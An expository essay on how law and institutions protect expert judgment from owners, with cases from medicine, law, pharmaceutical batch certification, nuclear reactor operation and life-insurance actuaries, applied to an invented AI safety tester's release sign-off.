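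The comparison suggests that when clinical judgments conflict with budgets, doctors can keep authority over what counts as good care while having little say over its funding. Where doctors share authority over both, they can argue about costs before a budget is fixed, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether financial concerns overrode a clinical judgment. Kuhlmann and colleagues mapped who held authority but did not follow particular disputes to see who won. They studied only one hospital per country and chose hospitals with good standards and extensive modern management, so the comparison leaves out hospitals where doctors and managers were in serious conflict.

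### Community, clans and trust among colleagues

Adler and Kwon (2007), in *Community, Market, and Hierarchy in the Evolving Organization of Professional Work*, agree with Freidson that there is a third way of coordinating people besides markets and hierarchies, but they give it the broader name of community. Hierarchies coordinate people by authority, markets by price and communities by trust. A profession is then one kind of community, whose members trust one another because they share training and values. Real organisations use all three. In an American medical group, colleagues make most decisions together, but the group also pays doctors partly by what they bill and gives somebody the power to assign tasks.

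Adler and Kwon value community mainly because it is good at producing and spreading knowledge. Markets handle published knowledge badly because anyone can use it without paying, and hierarchies handle unwritten skill badly because it stays with the people who practise it. But a community can become closed and inward-looking. In a 2008 article with Charles Heckscher, which Evetts summarises, Adler and Kwon argued that the three principles may strengthen one another, because market pressure often pushes experts into cross-disciplinary teams.

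William Ouchi, an American management scholar, had made a similar division in 1980 between markets, bureaucracies and "clans". A clan controls its members by making them want the same things, which is useful when nobody can measure performance well enough to price or supervise it. His main example was the large Japanese company that hired people young, kept them for decades and taught them to treat its goals as their own. Adler and Kwon prefer "community" because "clan" sounds traditional. Unlike a profession, a clan can exist entirely within one company, and the values its members share can be the company's values. For anyone interested in protecting a judgment, this difference matters more than the choice of name.

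If Ines's five colleagues were also close friends who joined the company because they believed in its mission, and they trusted one another and the executives, they would be a community in Adler and Kwon's sense. This might make them better at finding faults in the model, since people share doubts more freely with those they trust. But their trust wouldn't stop an executive who decided to do without it, and Ines would have nobody outside the group to appeal to. Unlike a company clan, a profession has many members who work elsewhere, owe the employer nothing and hold to standards the employer didn't teach them.

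A German line of theory tries to explain why some work needs control by colleagues and not merely trust. *Coping with Crises* (Münte and Scheid, 2017) sets out the ideas of the sociologist Ulrich Oevermann, who used "crisis" for any moment when a routine fails or a new option opens and somebody has to choose without a settled rule. Doctors and lawyers deal with such moments for other people. Each case has its own history, so a bureaucratic supervisor can't check the work against a directive, and market demand can't measure its quality. That leaves control to practitioners, who continually argue about what a case required. Münte and Scheid conclude that professional autonomy is more than a cover for privilege.

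The argument gives a good reason for colleagues to be the judges, but it does not show that they will judge one another strictly. Adler and Kwon note that professionals have historically resisted checks on their methods and results, even when peers carried them out. They have mostly relied on long training to control who enters the profession. Thorough checks at entry, with none afterward, are a weak guarantee of any particular judgment a professional makes decades later.

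*Professionalism redundant, reshaped, or reinvigorated?* (Martin, Armstrong and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens when somebody tries to use these loyalties deliberately. The researchers used ethnography, the close observation of people at work, to study three projects to improve health care in England. They wanted to know how far an appeal to professionalism could draw clinicians into raising the quality of a service. Practitioners strongly supported the principle, but turning that support into a willingness to change their practice proved much harder. Some of the projects' tactics departed sharply from the traditional picture of colleagues keeping one another in line. The paper also describes divisions between professional groups, in a system where markets and managers had great influence.

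These projects asked clinicians to change their own practice, not to oppose a manager over a budget, so they are only indirect evidence about that kind of conflict. Even so, the result gives little reason to hope that a shared professional spirit will be enough. If an appeal to professionalism struggles to change the habits of people who already agree with it, it is unlikely to restrain a finance director who disagrees. Martin and colleagues recommend combining professionalism with other logics, "creatively but carefully". For a safety expert, that probably means having a rule or a contract to point to as well as a principle.

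### More than three logics

Other theorists besides Freidson have written about logics. In 1991 the American sociologists Roger Friedland and Robert Alford argued that each of the main institutions of Western society has a central logic, a set of practices and symbols from which people take their goals and learn how to act. They named five such institutions: the capitalist market, the bureaucratic state, democracy, the nuclear family and Christianity. In 2004 Patricia Thornton revised the list to include the professions, along with the market, the corporation, the state, the family and religions, and in 2012 she, William Ocasio and Michael Lounsbury added community. Researchers in this tradition expect several logics to operate in the same field, sometimes for decades, without any of them becoming dominant. They also study what happens when one does. Thornton and Ocasio found in 1999 that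 when American college publishing moved from a professional logic to a market one, its companies also changed how they replaced their chief executives.

Freidson asked only who controls a piece of work, a narrower question than Friedland and Alford's. A tester's family or religion may matter greatly to her, but it doesn't normally determine her tasks or how her results are judged. His third logic can therefore still be special even if the wider theory's list grows from five to six to seven. According to *Institutional inconsistencies and professionals' hidden institutional work in Russian pandemic-affected healthcare*, health-care researchers who use the wider theory most commonly distinguish professional, managerial and market logics, which correspond to Freidson's three. Others keep adding logics. Ferlie (2017), in *Personalisation*, discusses a proposal to treat standardisation and customisation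 as separate, competing logics. At some point the word stops explaining anything, since one can find a "logic" behind any lasting habit.

Thornton's longer list corrects Freidson on one point by separating the state from the corporation. Freidson had put both under bureaucracy because both work through rules and superiors. They are very different to a safety expert, who may take orders from both a government inspector and a company vice-president but may need the inspector's power to resist the vice-president. Thornton and her colleagues also list professions and community separately, which counts against treating one as part of the other, as Adler and Kwon do.

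The claim that logics coexist is better supported than the claim that there are seven of them. Kruse and colleagues, who added a logic of care to Freidson's three, interviewed managers, care workers, residents, relatives and outside experts about three for-profit nursing homes in the Netherlands. They found that the homes combined the logics differently for each aspect of life. The surroundings and conditions were the most commercial part. The care itself followed a professional logic that drew on personal relationships and left more room for the individual than bureaucratic procedure would. Yet when carers responded mainly to what residents wanted, they were also following market logic. One therefore has to ask which logic governs each kind of decision in such a home, rather than which governs the home as a whole.

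### How much professional control does one decision need?

A single judgment can be safe from interference even if the third logic doesn't exist in pure form anywhere. None of the seven European hospitals came close to Freidson's full model, but in several of them doctors had the most control over quality while managers or the state controlled the budget. Similarly, Ines's company could set her salary, choose which models she tests, set the launch date and cancel the product, and still let her decide whether to sign.

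However, there is a limit to how far professional control can be mixed with the other two logics. If the company also decides who may sign, what her results mean and what happens to her when she refuses, the signature is hers in name only. Protecting a judgment therefore requires elements from several parts of Freidson's model at once, applied to one decision. It also requires some money, because a five-week retest protects nobody if the company will pay for only one week. Authority over quality was similarly worth less in a hospital where someone else had fixed the budget.

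Keeping the protected area small has some advantages. In Eriksen and Andreassen's symposium, Daniel Muzio examines how accountants and lawyers failed to prevent, or helped with, corporate misconduct in scandals such as Enron. He attributes such failures to professional boundaries that were too weak, too strong or too uncertain. Weak boundaries are the familiar danger for an employed expert, but a profession with very strong ones may stop listening to anybody else, and Muzio includes "collective myopia" among the mechanisms of failure. A rule that gives testers the final say only on whether a result is sound is easier to state than a broader rule, and less likely to protect their mistakes from challenge.

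Such a rule still needs the backing of somebody the company can't overrule. In Freidson's model this is the occupation, backed by the state. For a single decision it might be a licensing board, a court or a regulator, whether or not the experts form a complete profession. Some American states, for example, restrict by law who may own a medical practice, to keep investors out of doctors' decisions, but leave much of the rest of medicine to the market.

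## How have medicine and law tried to stop owners from directing professional judgment?

The laws that keep investors from owning medical practices rest on a doctrine called the corporate practice of medicine, which extends the ordinary ban on practising without a licence. A corporation cannot hold a medical licence, so it may not employ a doctor to practise on its behalf or own the practice where the doctor works. A similar rule for American lawyers forbids non-lawyers from owning any share of a law firm. On paper, these rules go further than any other protection because they try to exclude outside owners altogether.

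The medical version varies widely from state to state. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, reports that more than 30 states have such rules and that enforcement is uneven. United States of Care's *Corporate Practice of Medicine One Pager* (2026) counts more than a dozen states with no protection of this kind. Oregon's ban dates to a 1947 decision of its Supreme Court. The preamble to the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 951* (2025) attributes the ban to a conflict between the "economic imperatives" of for-profit companies and the needs of patients. Most states also make exceptions, and the one for hospitals matters most.

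### The medical staff inside a hospital

A hospital needs buildings, scanners and hundreds of nurses, which doctors can seldom pay for themselves. States therefore let other people own hospitals, and most let hospitals employ doctors. An internal body, the organised medical staff, protects doctors' judgment there. Any hospital that takes patients from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must have one. The staff has its own bylaws, examines the credentials of doctors who apply to work in the hospital and recommends which of them to appoint. It answers to the hospital's governing board for the quality of care.

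The board approves the bylaws and makes the final appointments, so how far the staff governs itself depends on what the board will tolerate or the courts will enforce. A 2004 California statute gives medical staffs the right to choose their own officers, collect dues and hire their own lawyer, and forbids boards from unreasonably withholding approval of bylaws. The board of Minnesota's Avera Marshall hospital changed the bylaws over its doctors' objections. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the medical staff could sue, and that the bylaws were a contract between the hospital and the doctors.

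The arrangement developed when most doctors on a hospital's staff had their own practices and brought their patients with them. The hospital needed these doctors but did not pay them. A salaried doctor has the same vote in staff elections but much more to lose. Hospitals can also contract out a whole department to one outside group and later replace it with another. The first group's doctors then lose their work at that hospital even though nobody has questioned their competence, and the medical staff may have no say.

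### How investors get round the ban

Suppose an investment firm wants to buy a group of skin clinics in a state with the ban. It cannot buy the medical practice, so it sets up a management services organisation, a company that anybody may own and that sells administrative services to doctors. This company buys everything that is not medical, such as the offices and equipment, and pays the selling doctors in cash and sometimes in its own shares. The medical practice is a separate professional corporation, wholly owned by a doctor, that employs the clinicians. The two companies then sign a long contract under which the practice pays a management fee. In the version the law firm Chapman describes, the management company typically bears all the practice's costs except doctors' pay, benefits and malpractice costs.

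Doctors could still be in charge under this arrangement, depending on who owns the professional corporation. *The Corporate Backdoor to Medicine* (Rooke-Ley, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the management company often installs a "friendly" physician, such as its own chief medical officer, who obtains licences in many states and becomes the sole owner of the company's practices there. According to the LPE Project's *State Efforts to Rein in Corporate Medicine*, a single doctor may be the nominal owner of dozens or even hundreds of practices. The friendly physician also signs an agreement that lets the management company choose or approve any later owner. An owner who began to side with the clinicians would therefore have little bargaining power.

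In Freidson's terms, such a practice keeps its jurisdiction and its labour-market shelter. Only doctors treat patients, and a doctor owns the shares. But the management company may decide whom to hire, how many patients to book and what to charge. Rooke-Ley and colleagues cite press reports in which doctors at Optum described pressure to see more patients and to record diagnoses they believed were wrong. Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, employs or is affiliated with about a tenth of American physicians.

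Courts have seldom had to decide whether these structures are legal. In California, a physicians' group accused Envision Healthcare, an emergency-room staffing company backed by private equity, of using a friendly owner to control doctors' schedules, staffing and billing. The judge let the case go ahead, and Envision left the state before a final ruling.

### What Oregon and California changed

Oregon's SB 951, which became law in June 2025, bars a management company and its staff from owning most of a practice's shares, voting them, or controlling their sale except for listed causes such as the loss of the owner's licence. It also bans "de facto control" that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 676.555*, such control includes having the final say over hiring and firing clinicians, their pay and hours, staffing levels, the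 time a clinician may spend with a patient, clinical standards, diagnostic coding, prices or contracts with insurers.

Much of that list looks like ordinary business, but ordinary business decisions can limit clinical judgment. A doctor who gets eight minutes per patient has less room for clinical judgment even if no manager ever mentions a diagnosis. The law also voids many of the contract clauses that keep clinicians from joining a competitor or criticising the company, and it lets clinicians and practices sue for damages. The restrictions on management companies began in January 2026 for new arrangements and will begin in January 2029 for older ones (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026, *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws*).

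Manko, Madden and Rafti, in *Oregon Governor Signs S.B. 951*, point out that the shares may still be transferred if the practice breaches its management contract, which they expect to give investors "some comfort". The management company usually writes much of that contract. The restrictions on management companies do not apply to hospitals and their clinics, nursing homes, or most providers of mental health care.

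The first test came within months. Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group of 41 doctors and physician assistants, had staffed the PeaceHealth hospital system's emergency departments for about 35 years. In February 2026 PeaceHealth announced that it would replace them with ApolloMD, a Georgia company. The new doctors would work for a practice whose sole owner was an Illinois physician affiliated with ApolloMD. The local group sued in April. In its *Plaintiffs Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the group called the new practice a "front organization" and asked the court to dissolve it. In Michigan Public's *Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle* (2026), one of the group's doctors said that under ApolloMD, someone who complained too much might stop getting shifts. ApolloMD's chief executive replied that the company does not interfere with how its doctors practise.

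The federal judge asked whether the arrangement was "a shell game", but the parties settled on 6 May before he ruled. PeaceHealth said it would negotiate a three-year contract with the local group for two of the three hospitals. The sponsor of SB 951 told Eckert (2026), in *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan*, that the law had worked. The law surely helped, but PeaceHealth was also under other pressure. The governor had intervened, more than 6,800 people had signed a petition, and, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, all 41 clinicians had agreed in writing not to work for ApolloMD for at least 90 days. The clinicians' agreement was professional control in its simplest form, because the hospitals could not easily find so many qualified people elsewhere.

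The case also showed the weakness of the hospital exemption. In April PeaceHealth had put its top Oregon executive on leave amid allegations that he had tried to dictate patient care against clinicians' judgment. SB 951 restricts management companies, but the alleged interference came from inside the hospital system.

California's SB 351, which the governor signed in October 2025, regulates investors' conduct and leaves ownership to older laws. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 351* (2025), forbids private-equity groups and hedge funds to interfere with doctors' and dentists' decisions about tests, referrals, treatment or the number of patients they see. It also bars them from controlling medical records, billing codes or the choice of equipment, and from hiring or firing clinicians based on clinical competence. Investors may advise on these business matters as long as a doctor or dentist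 makes the final decision. They may not stop clinicians from commenting publicly on the quality of care or on how the investors raise revenue. California's Attorney General can enforce the act, whereas Oregon also lets injured clinicians sue. California also exempts hospital systems.

Other states have followed, often with weaker measures. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *2026 State Healthcare Policy Review* (2026) counts nine laws on health care investors across six states that year, and says many of the strongest proposals were narrowed or failed. In September 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and five other members of Congress introduced a bill for a national ban modelled on Oregon's. Halleman (2026), in *Private equity may skirt oversight with nonprofit healthcare joint ventures*, reports that investors are adapting by forming partnerships with nonprofit organisations, which may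 again put them beyond the rules.

### What a change of owner does to care

The best-known evidence comes from hospitals, where outside ownership was already legal. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) examined what happened after private-equity firms bought 51 American hospitals. Their Medicare claims data from 2009 to 2019 covered 662,095 stays at those hospitals and 4,160,720 stays at 259 similar hospitals that private equity had not bought. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change at the purchased hospitals with the change at the others over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that altered both groups equally, such as a new Medicare rule.

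After a purchase, harms that patients suffered in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4 per cent relative to the comparison hospitals. This amounted to between four and five extra cases per 10,000 stays. Most were falls or bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. Surgical infections doubled, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 stays, although the hospitals were doing fewer operations (Medical Xpress, 2023). Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The researchers thought that the purchased hospitals were transferring more patients elsewhere, and that staffing cuts might explain the extra falls and infections.

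If staffing explains the harm to patients, the new owners caused it without overruling any medical opinions, and a rule against interfering with diagnoses would not have prevented it. A rule like Oregon's, which stops management companies from controlling staffing levels, might have helped, but Oregon's exempts hospitals.

A 2025 study of emergency departments and intensive care by Kannan, Song and others in *Annals of Internal Medicine* supports the staffing explanation. Purchased hospitals cut spending on emergency-department salaries by about 18 per cent relative to comparison hospitals, and deaths among Medicare patients in those departments rose by about 13 per cent.

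Other studies find no harm, or some benefit. In 2022 Cerullo and colleagues studied Medicare patients with five acute conditions, including heart attack, stroke and pneumonia. Heart-attack patients died somewhat less often after private equity bought a hospital, and mortality from the other conditions did not clearly change. Rooke-Ley and colleagues also mention research in which fertility clinics achieved better results after corporations bought them. Fertility may be a special case, because American clinics have to report their success rates, and many patients pay for treatment themselves and can compare those rates before choosing. Few patients can compare hospitals' night-time staffing.

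Prices show a more consistent pattern than quality does. Rooke-Ley and colleagues cite price increases of 11 per cent after private-equity purchases in dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology, and of 70 per cent in newborn care. Hannon (2026), in *California's Targeting of Private Equity Looks More Like Misplaced Anger Than Good Policy*, considers the evidence linking investors to rising costs weak and puts more blame on hospital mergers. Both explanations could be true, since hospital systems and investors can each buy up local competitors and raise prices. None of these studies compares states with strict bans to states without them, so they are evidence of what some owners do but provide very little evidence on whether the doctrine stops them.

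### Who may own a law firm

Lawyers wrote their version of the ban into their ethics rules. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with non-lawyers, with a few exceptions, and from forming a partnership with a non-lawyer to practise law. It also bars them from practising in a company in which a non-lawyer owns an interest, serves as a director or has the right to control their judgment. Lawyers also may not let anyone who recommends, employs or pays them direct their professional judgment in serving a client.

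Only the last of these protects judgment directly. The other three exist because interference is hard to prove. An investor who wants personal-injury cases settled quickly, to bring in cash before the end of the year, can push for this without mentioning any particular client. The rule avoids this problem by keeping investors out, just as a ban on gifts to judges removes the need to prove which gifts were bribes.

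In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 lets non-lawyers own all or part of a licensed law firm, known as an alternative business structure, but the firm's lawyers must still act independently. Regulators must approve anyone who wants a substantial stake. Non-lawyer owners and managers have a legal duty not to cause the firm's lawyers to break their professional rules. Each firm also needs a head of legal practice, a lawyer who must make sure it follows its licence terms and report failures to the regulator. Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4 from January 2021 and adopted a similar licensing system, in which every firm needs a compliance lawyer. By 2025 it had licensed more than a hundred firms.

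The complaints that opponents predicted have not appeared in large numbers. In 2014 the Legal Services Consumer Panel, an official watchdog in England and Wales, concluded that the predicted collapse in ethics had not happened. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford, examined the early years of reform in Arizona and of a similar experiment in Utah. It found no sign that clients faced substantially more harm than with ordinary firms. Most of the new providers served individuals or small businesses, which often go without a lawyer.

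Discipline cases do not suggest that lawyer-owned firms are safer either. The English firm Axiom Ince was owned by a solicitor when more than £60 million of client money went missing in 2023. Outside money brought a different kind of trouble to Slater and Gordon, an Australian firm that sold its shares on the stock exchange in 2007. A large British acquisition in 2015 nearly ruined the firm, its lenders ended up in control, and its shareholders lost almost everything. The case shows the dangers of debt and ambition more than any danger to lawyers' advice.

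However, complaint counts are seriously limited as evidence of lawyers' independence. A client may complain about a missed deadline or a large bill, but will rarely find out that a case settled for too little because an investor wanted cash. The data are better evidence that outside owners have not made legal services visibly worse than that they leave lawyers' judgment alone. Other states are still wary, and in 2025 California restricted its lawyers from sharing contingency fees, which depend on winning, with out-of-state firms owned by non-lawyers.

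### Judgment or income?

A profession that bans outside owners also keeps the profits for its members, and medicine's history gives reason to suspect that this is part of the motive. In the 1930s the Group Health Association, a cooperative of government employees in Washington, hired salaried doctors to treat its members. The cooperative had no investors and was owned by its patients, but the American Medical Association and the local medical society still tried to stop it by threatening to expel the doctors and pressing hospitals to turn them away. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld both organisations' criminal convictions under antitrust law.

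Doctors and lawyers who own their practices have financial interests too. A doctor who owns a scanner earns more by ordering scans, so a ban on outside investors removes one profit motive and leaves another. However, a medical board can take away a doctor's licence, whereas an investor has none to lose. This is a good argument for ownership by doctors when the owner practises in the clinic, but a very weak one when the owner is an absent doctor with two hundred clinics.

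One way to separate the two purposes is to ask who gains from each rule. Oregon's requirement that doctors own most of the practice gives them income as well as control, whether or not patients benefit. Its rule against clauses that silence criticism does not directly raise doctors' income, but it gives patients and regulators information they would otherwise lack. Voiding non-compete clauses serves both purposes, because it raises doctors' bargaining power over pay and lets a doctor who refuses an improper instruction find work in the same town. Freidson would not have been troubled by this mixture, since he thought a secure living helped make independence possible. But because doctors also gain financially from a ban on non-competes, the profession's support for one is poor evidence that it protects patients.

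The main drawback of these laws is that they limit practices' access to capital. Rooke-Ley and colleagues, who favour stronger laws, concede that some practices in financial trouble have to choose between an investor and a hospital system, so blocking the investor leaves only the hospital. Medical Economics' *State crackdowns on 'corporate medicine' may be backfiring on independent physicians* (2026) describes a brief from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, that makes this objection to SB 951. Hospitals acquired 7,600 practices between 2019 and 2024, and the institute warns that Oregon's law could lead more practices to sell to them. The exemption for hospitals strengthens the objection, because a doctor who moves from an investor's practice to a hospital exchanges an owner whom the law restrains for one whom it mostly doesn't.

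Senator Jeff Merkley's office (2026) says corporate entities now employ over 80 per cent of American doctors, up from 62 per cent in 2019. An earlier figure of nearly 80 per cent, which Rooke-Ley and colleagues take from the same series of studies, includes doctors who work for hospitals and health systems. So even a ban that covered every private-equity firm and insurer would leave a large share of doctors working for employers they don't control.

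### A business that needs outside capital

Developing the most advanced AI systems requires more computing equipment and data centres than any group of researchers could pay for from savings, fees or ordinary bank loans. If only qualified safety experts could own an AI company, as only lawyers can own most American law firms, the company could not raise the money and would not exist in its present form. The rule would be an indirect ban on the product, which people who want to stop AI development might welcome, but it would not improve the safety judgments of companies based in countries without the rule.

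The professional bans would not fit an AI company well even if money were no obstacle, because they cover professionals who sell judgments to patients and clients. Rule 5.4 does not stop a manufacturer from employing lawyers to advise it, although those lawyers must report serious wrongdoing to their superiors. Ines, the invented tester, is in much the same position as a company lawyer, since she too advises her own employer.

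Testers could instead own separate practices, and AI companies could be required to hire one before releasing a model. Investors could then pay for the data centres without owning any part of the safety work. A company might defeat this with a version of the friendly-physician arrangement, in which it chooses the practice's owner, supplies its computers and staff under a long contract, and keeps the right to name the next owner. Even a truly separate practice would depend on fees from the companies it tests, as auditors do.

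A rule about conduct would be easier for a company that needs investors to meet than a rule about ownership. It would let anyone own the company but name the decisions that owners and executives may not make or punish, as California's SB 351 does for doctors. Oregon's list could guide which decisions to include. Ines's employer would lose the final say over who works on the safety team and whether they keep their jobs, how long a test runs, what counts as a sound result, and what testers may tell outsiders about their findings.

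Hospitals are the closest precedent in medicine for AI companies, because they also needed more capital than their professionals could provide. Lawmakers let outsiders own hospitals and relied on the organised medical staff to judge the quality of care. An AI company could give its safety staff similar rights, including the right to elect officers, have their own lawyer and adopt bylaws that the board cannot rewrite alone. But hospital doctors gained their standing when they had their own patients and incomes, and safety staff on a company salary would start with neither.

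## Can an employee hold a legal power to stop the company's product or plant?

Unlike a doctor in private practice, a salaried expert has no patients to take elsewhere, but the law can give the expert some of the same power. In several industries, a company may not operate without an employee whose duties are set by statute as well as by an employment contract. Such posts exist in drug manufacture, nuclear power, life insurance and data protection. Some of these employees can stop the company's work, while others can only advise on it.

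### The Qualified Person in a medicines factory

To get a licence to make medicines in the European Union, a company must have a "Qualified Person" permanently available. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) normally requires this person to have a four-year university degree in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, and two years' experience of testing medicines in a licensed factory. An owner with these qualifications may fill the post themselves.

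In the EU, no batch of a medicine may go on sale until a Qualified Person has certified in a register that the factory made and checked it as the medicine's marketing authorisation and the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice require. The Qualified Person does not decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator has already done that by weighing the medicine's benefits against its risks and issuing the authorisation, which fixes how the company must make and test the medicine.

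The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which took effect in April 2016 as part of the EU's manufacturing guide, describes the Qualified Person's job in detail. The Qualified Person must personally ensure three things, including that the factory's licence permits the certification. They may delegate another 21 checks, from supplier audits to laboratory results, to trained staff or outside firms, as long as they have continuing grounds to rely on them. Much of the Qualified Person's judgment is therefore about whether to trust other people's work.

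### A batch the manager wants to ship

Suppose that a factory has filled 60,000 vials of an antibiotic, and a hospital supplier expects them on Friday. The finished vials pass every test, but the records show that a mixing tank ran three degrees too warm for forty minutes. The plant manager wants to ship. The Qualified Person, Tomas, refuses to certify the batch. (The case is invented, but the rules are real.)

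The vials are already in quarantine, and Annex 16 requires them to stay there until certification, with safeguards such as separate storage or a computer system that blocks them from being booked into saleable stock. Tomas doesn't have to do anything to stop the shipment, because the manager can't ship the vials without a signature.

The manager argues that the fault was trivial. A Qualified Person may consider excusing an unexpected deviation only when the product meets its registered specifications. These vials do, so Tomas has discretion. He may certify them if staff have investigated thoroughly, corrected the root cause, and concluded that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. He asks for laboratory data, which will take three weeks, on how the extra heat affects the antibiotic. *The QP should decide or "lessons learned"* (Rabus, 2020) reports that experts at a 2019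 conference session also advised asking for data, because others more readily accept a decision based on it.

The manager goes to the head of quality, then to the chief executive. Either can pay for faster tests and may persuade Tomas that he is wrong, but neither can sign in his place. The certificate has to come from a Qualified Person of the manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation.

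A large company may have several such people, and Annex 16 has no rule against asking a colleague who takes a milder view. That colleague would have to consider the same deviation, and inspectors could look up the signature for at least five years. This discourages careless signing, but a company that looks around may still find someone more lenient.

The company could also dismiss Tomas. The European Union directive does not forbid this, so he would have to rely on national employment law. The directive does require the company to enable a Qualified Person to do the job, for example by providing facilities, and to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces one unexpectedly. The duty to notify is some help to Tomas, because a regulator that learns of his sudden departure and finds the disputed vials on sale the next day will want to know why, and its inspectors may enter the factory at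 any time.

If the manager shipped the vials without a certificate, the company would break the law and risk losing its licence to make anything, all over one batch. So the vials wait until Tomas has seen the data. If the data are reassuring, he signs the certificate, and if not, the company cannot sell the vials. He cannot order a new thermostat for the tank, but he can refuse to certify the next batch until somebody has corrected the cause of the fault.

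### What Qualified Persons report

Evidence on how often real managers behave like this one is mostly anecdotal. People at the session Rabus describes said that pressure comes from packaging, the laboratory and logistics as well as management, "often from all sides". They recommended writing independence from management into the job description, but agreed that this would not remove the pressure.

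A Qualified Person is personally liable for the work, and the insurance companies usually buy for their directors does not cover the post. The participants agreed, though, that private claims against Qualified Persons were very rare. They could recall only old scandals over blood products, including one in Austria in which a Qualified Person faced a prison sentence. The threat of liability is probably useful mainly as a reason a Qualified Person can give a manager for refusing.

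The only survey figures are on a different question, whether the holders would certify a batch when inspectors have found that a factory in the medicine's supply chain breaks the manufacturing rules. ECA's *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* reports 413 replies from nearly 1,800 members of the holders' own association. Of the respondents, 44 per cent would be prepared to certify the batch to prevent a shortage, and 60 per cent would if patients critically needed the medicine and had no good alternative. More than 90 per cent thought they would have to contact the authorities first.

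The poll did not ask about pressure from employers, and fewer than a quarter of the members answered. Still, patients can suffer from a missing medicine as well as from a bad one, and the poll suggests that holders of this power do not automatically assume that refusal is the safe choice. It also suggests that they expect to share the hardest decisions with a regulator.

The post will remain after the directive that created its present form is repealed. The EU's new pharmaceutical law takes effect on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). ECA's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains that the law repeals the 2001 directive and moves the qualifications for the post to an annex without making them much easier to meet.

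### The senior operator in a reactor control room

American nuclear plants also depend on individually licensed operators. Federal regulations define a senior operator as someone licensed to manipulate a reactor's controls and to direct other licensed operators. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test. A plant manager without a licence may not legally operate the controls.

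Operators have the authority to shut the reactor down when they think its safety is in danger. Federal rules also let a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if nothing the licence permits would protect the public adequately. Nobody on site except a senior operator can approve such a departure.

The licence itself is much weaker than a doctor's. It covers only one plant, and the holder cannot transfer it. Under 10 C.F.R. Subpart F, it expires after six years, when the holder's employment ends, or when the company decides that the holder no longer needs it. Unlike a doctor who changes hospitals, an operator who leaves a plant after a quarrel must qualify again at the next one. In Freidson's terms, operators have jurisdiction over the controls, but their credential gives them little shelter in the labour market. A separate federal law protects nuclear workers who raise safety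 concerns.

Operators do use their power, and plants regularly report manual shutdowns. Most follow equipment faults covered by a written procedure, and few show whether an operator would defy a manager. An incident at Watts Bar, a plant in Tennessee run by the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), is better evidence.

On 11 November 2015, Watts Bar was restarting a reactor after a maintenance outage. One of the lines that drain water from the cooling system was out of use while workers repaired a valve on it. The control-room crew closed a second line and kept heating the plant with only a small back-up drain. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, then rose from about 45 to 79 per cent in an hour and twenty minutes, and the crew could not control it. They reopened the second line before the level passed its high alarm, but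 they skipped the step of starting a pump first, which the procedure required. The control-room log contained nothing about the loss of control.

The people with the legal power to stop were in the control room throughout, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded in 2020 that the crew had proceeded despite uncertainty and "allowed production to override safety". An outage control centre elsewhere on the site, which managed the maintenance work, knew what the crew was doing. In 2016 the NRC had already warned TVA that some operations staff might not feel free to raise concerns, and that people outside the control room might have unduly influenced and directed licensed operators.

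It took five years for the NRC (2020) to fine TVA $903,471 and cite two managers and a plant operator individually. The NRC also cited two licensed operators on duty that day for breaching their own licences, though not wilfully. The shift manager had told investigators in December 2015 that nobody had raised concerns about the startup and that nobody outside the control room had influenced the decision to continue. The NRC found that he had deliberately given information he knew was incomplete and inaccurate.

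TVA accepted that its staff had not acted conservatively but denied deliberate misconduct, with one exception. It also argued that the violations had little significance for safety. The NRC dropped five other accusations that TVA had given it inaccurate information. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* quotes a report in which TVA's inspector general found that management had improperly influenced one of the company's own inquiries, which was supposed to be independent, and that TVA staff had written its executive summary.

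A newer federal reactor rule allows machines to take on some of the operator's role. Under the version in the eCFR, a plant may vary its output to follow demand for electricity if either an operator or an automatic system can immediately refuse demands that would challenge safe operation. People can't wear down an automatic system by arguing with it, but they still have to choose its settings.

### The appointed actuary and Equitable Life

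A life insurer's promises can last fifty years, and the company can become unable to keep them long before any customer notices. To guard against this, Parliament created the post of appointed actuary in 1973. Every British life insurer had to appoint an actuary, a specialist in the mathematics of long-term financial risk. The actuary had to be a fellow of one of the two professional bodies, and later also needed a practising certificate from those bodies.

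The actuary valued the insurer's liabilities each year. The company could not take profits out of its life fund unless this valuation showed a surplus, which gave the actuary something close to a veto over payments to shareholders. The directors made most other decisions, including those on policyholders' bonuses, but were supposed to take the actuary's advice. Under professional guidance, an actuary who thought the company was on a dangerous course was to warn the directors first and then, if they did nothing, the regulator. The directors could dismiss the actuary but had to report the dismissal to the regulator. An actuary who failed in these duties faced professional discipline and possibly a lawsuit.

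Equitable Life, founded in 1762, had no shareholders. Until 1988 it sold pensions that guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into a yearly income. When market rates fell below the guarantee in the 1990s, the society paid smaller final bonuses to people who used it, which cancelled most of the guarantee's value. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled this unlawful. The ruling cost about £1.5 billion. Equitable could not find a buyer, closed to new business that December, and cut the value of pension policies by around 16 per cent the following summer.

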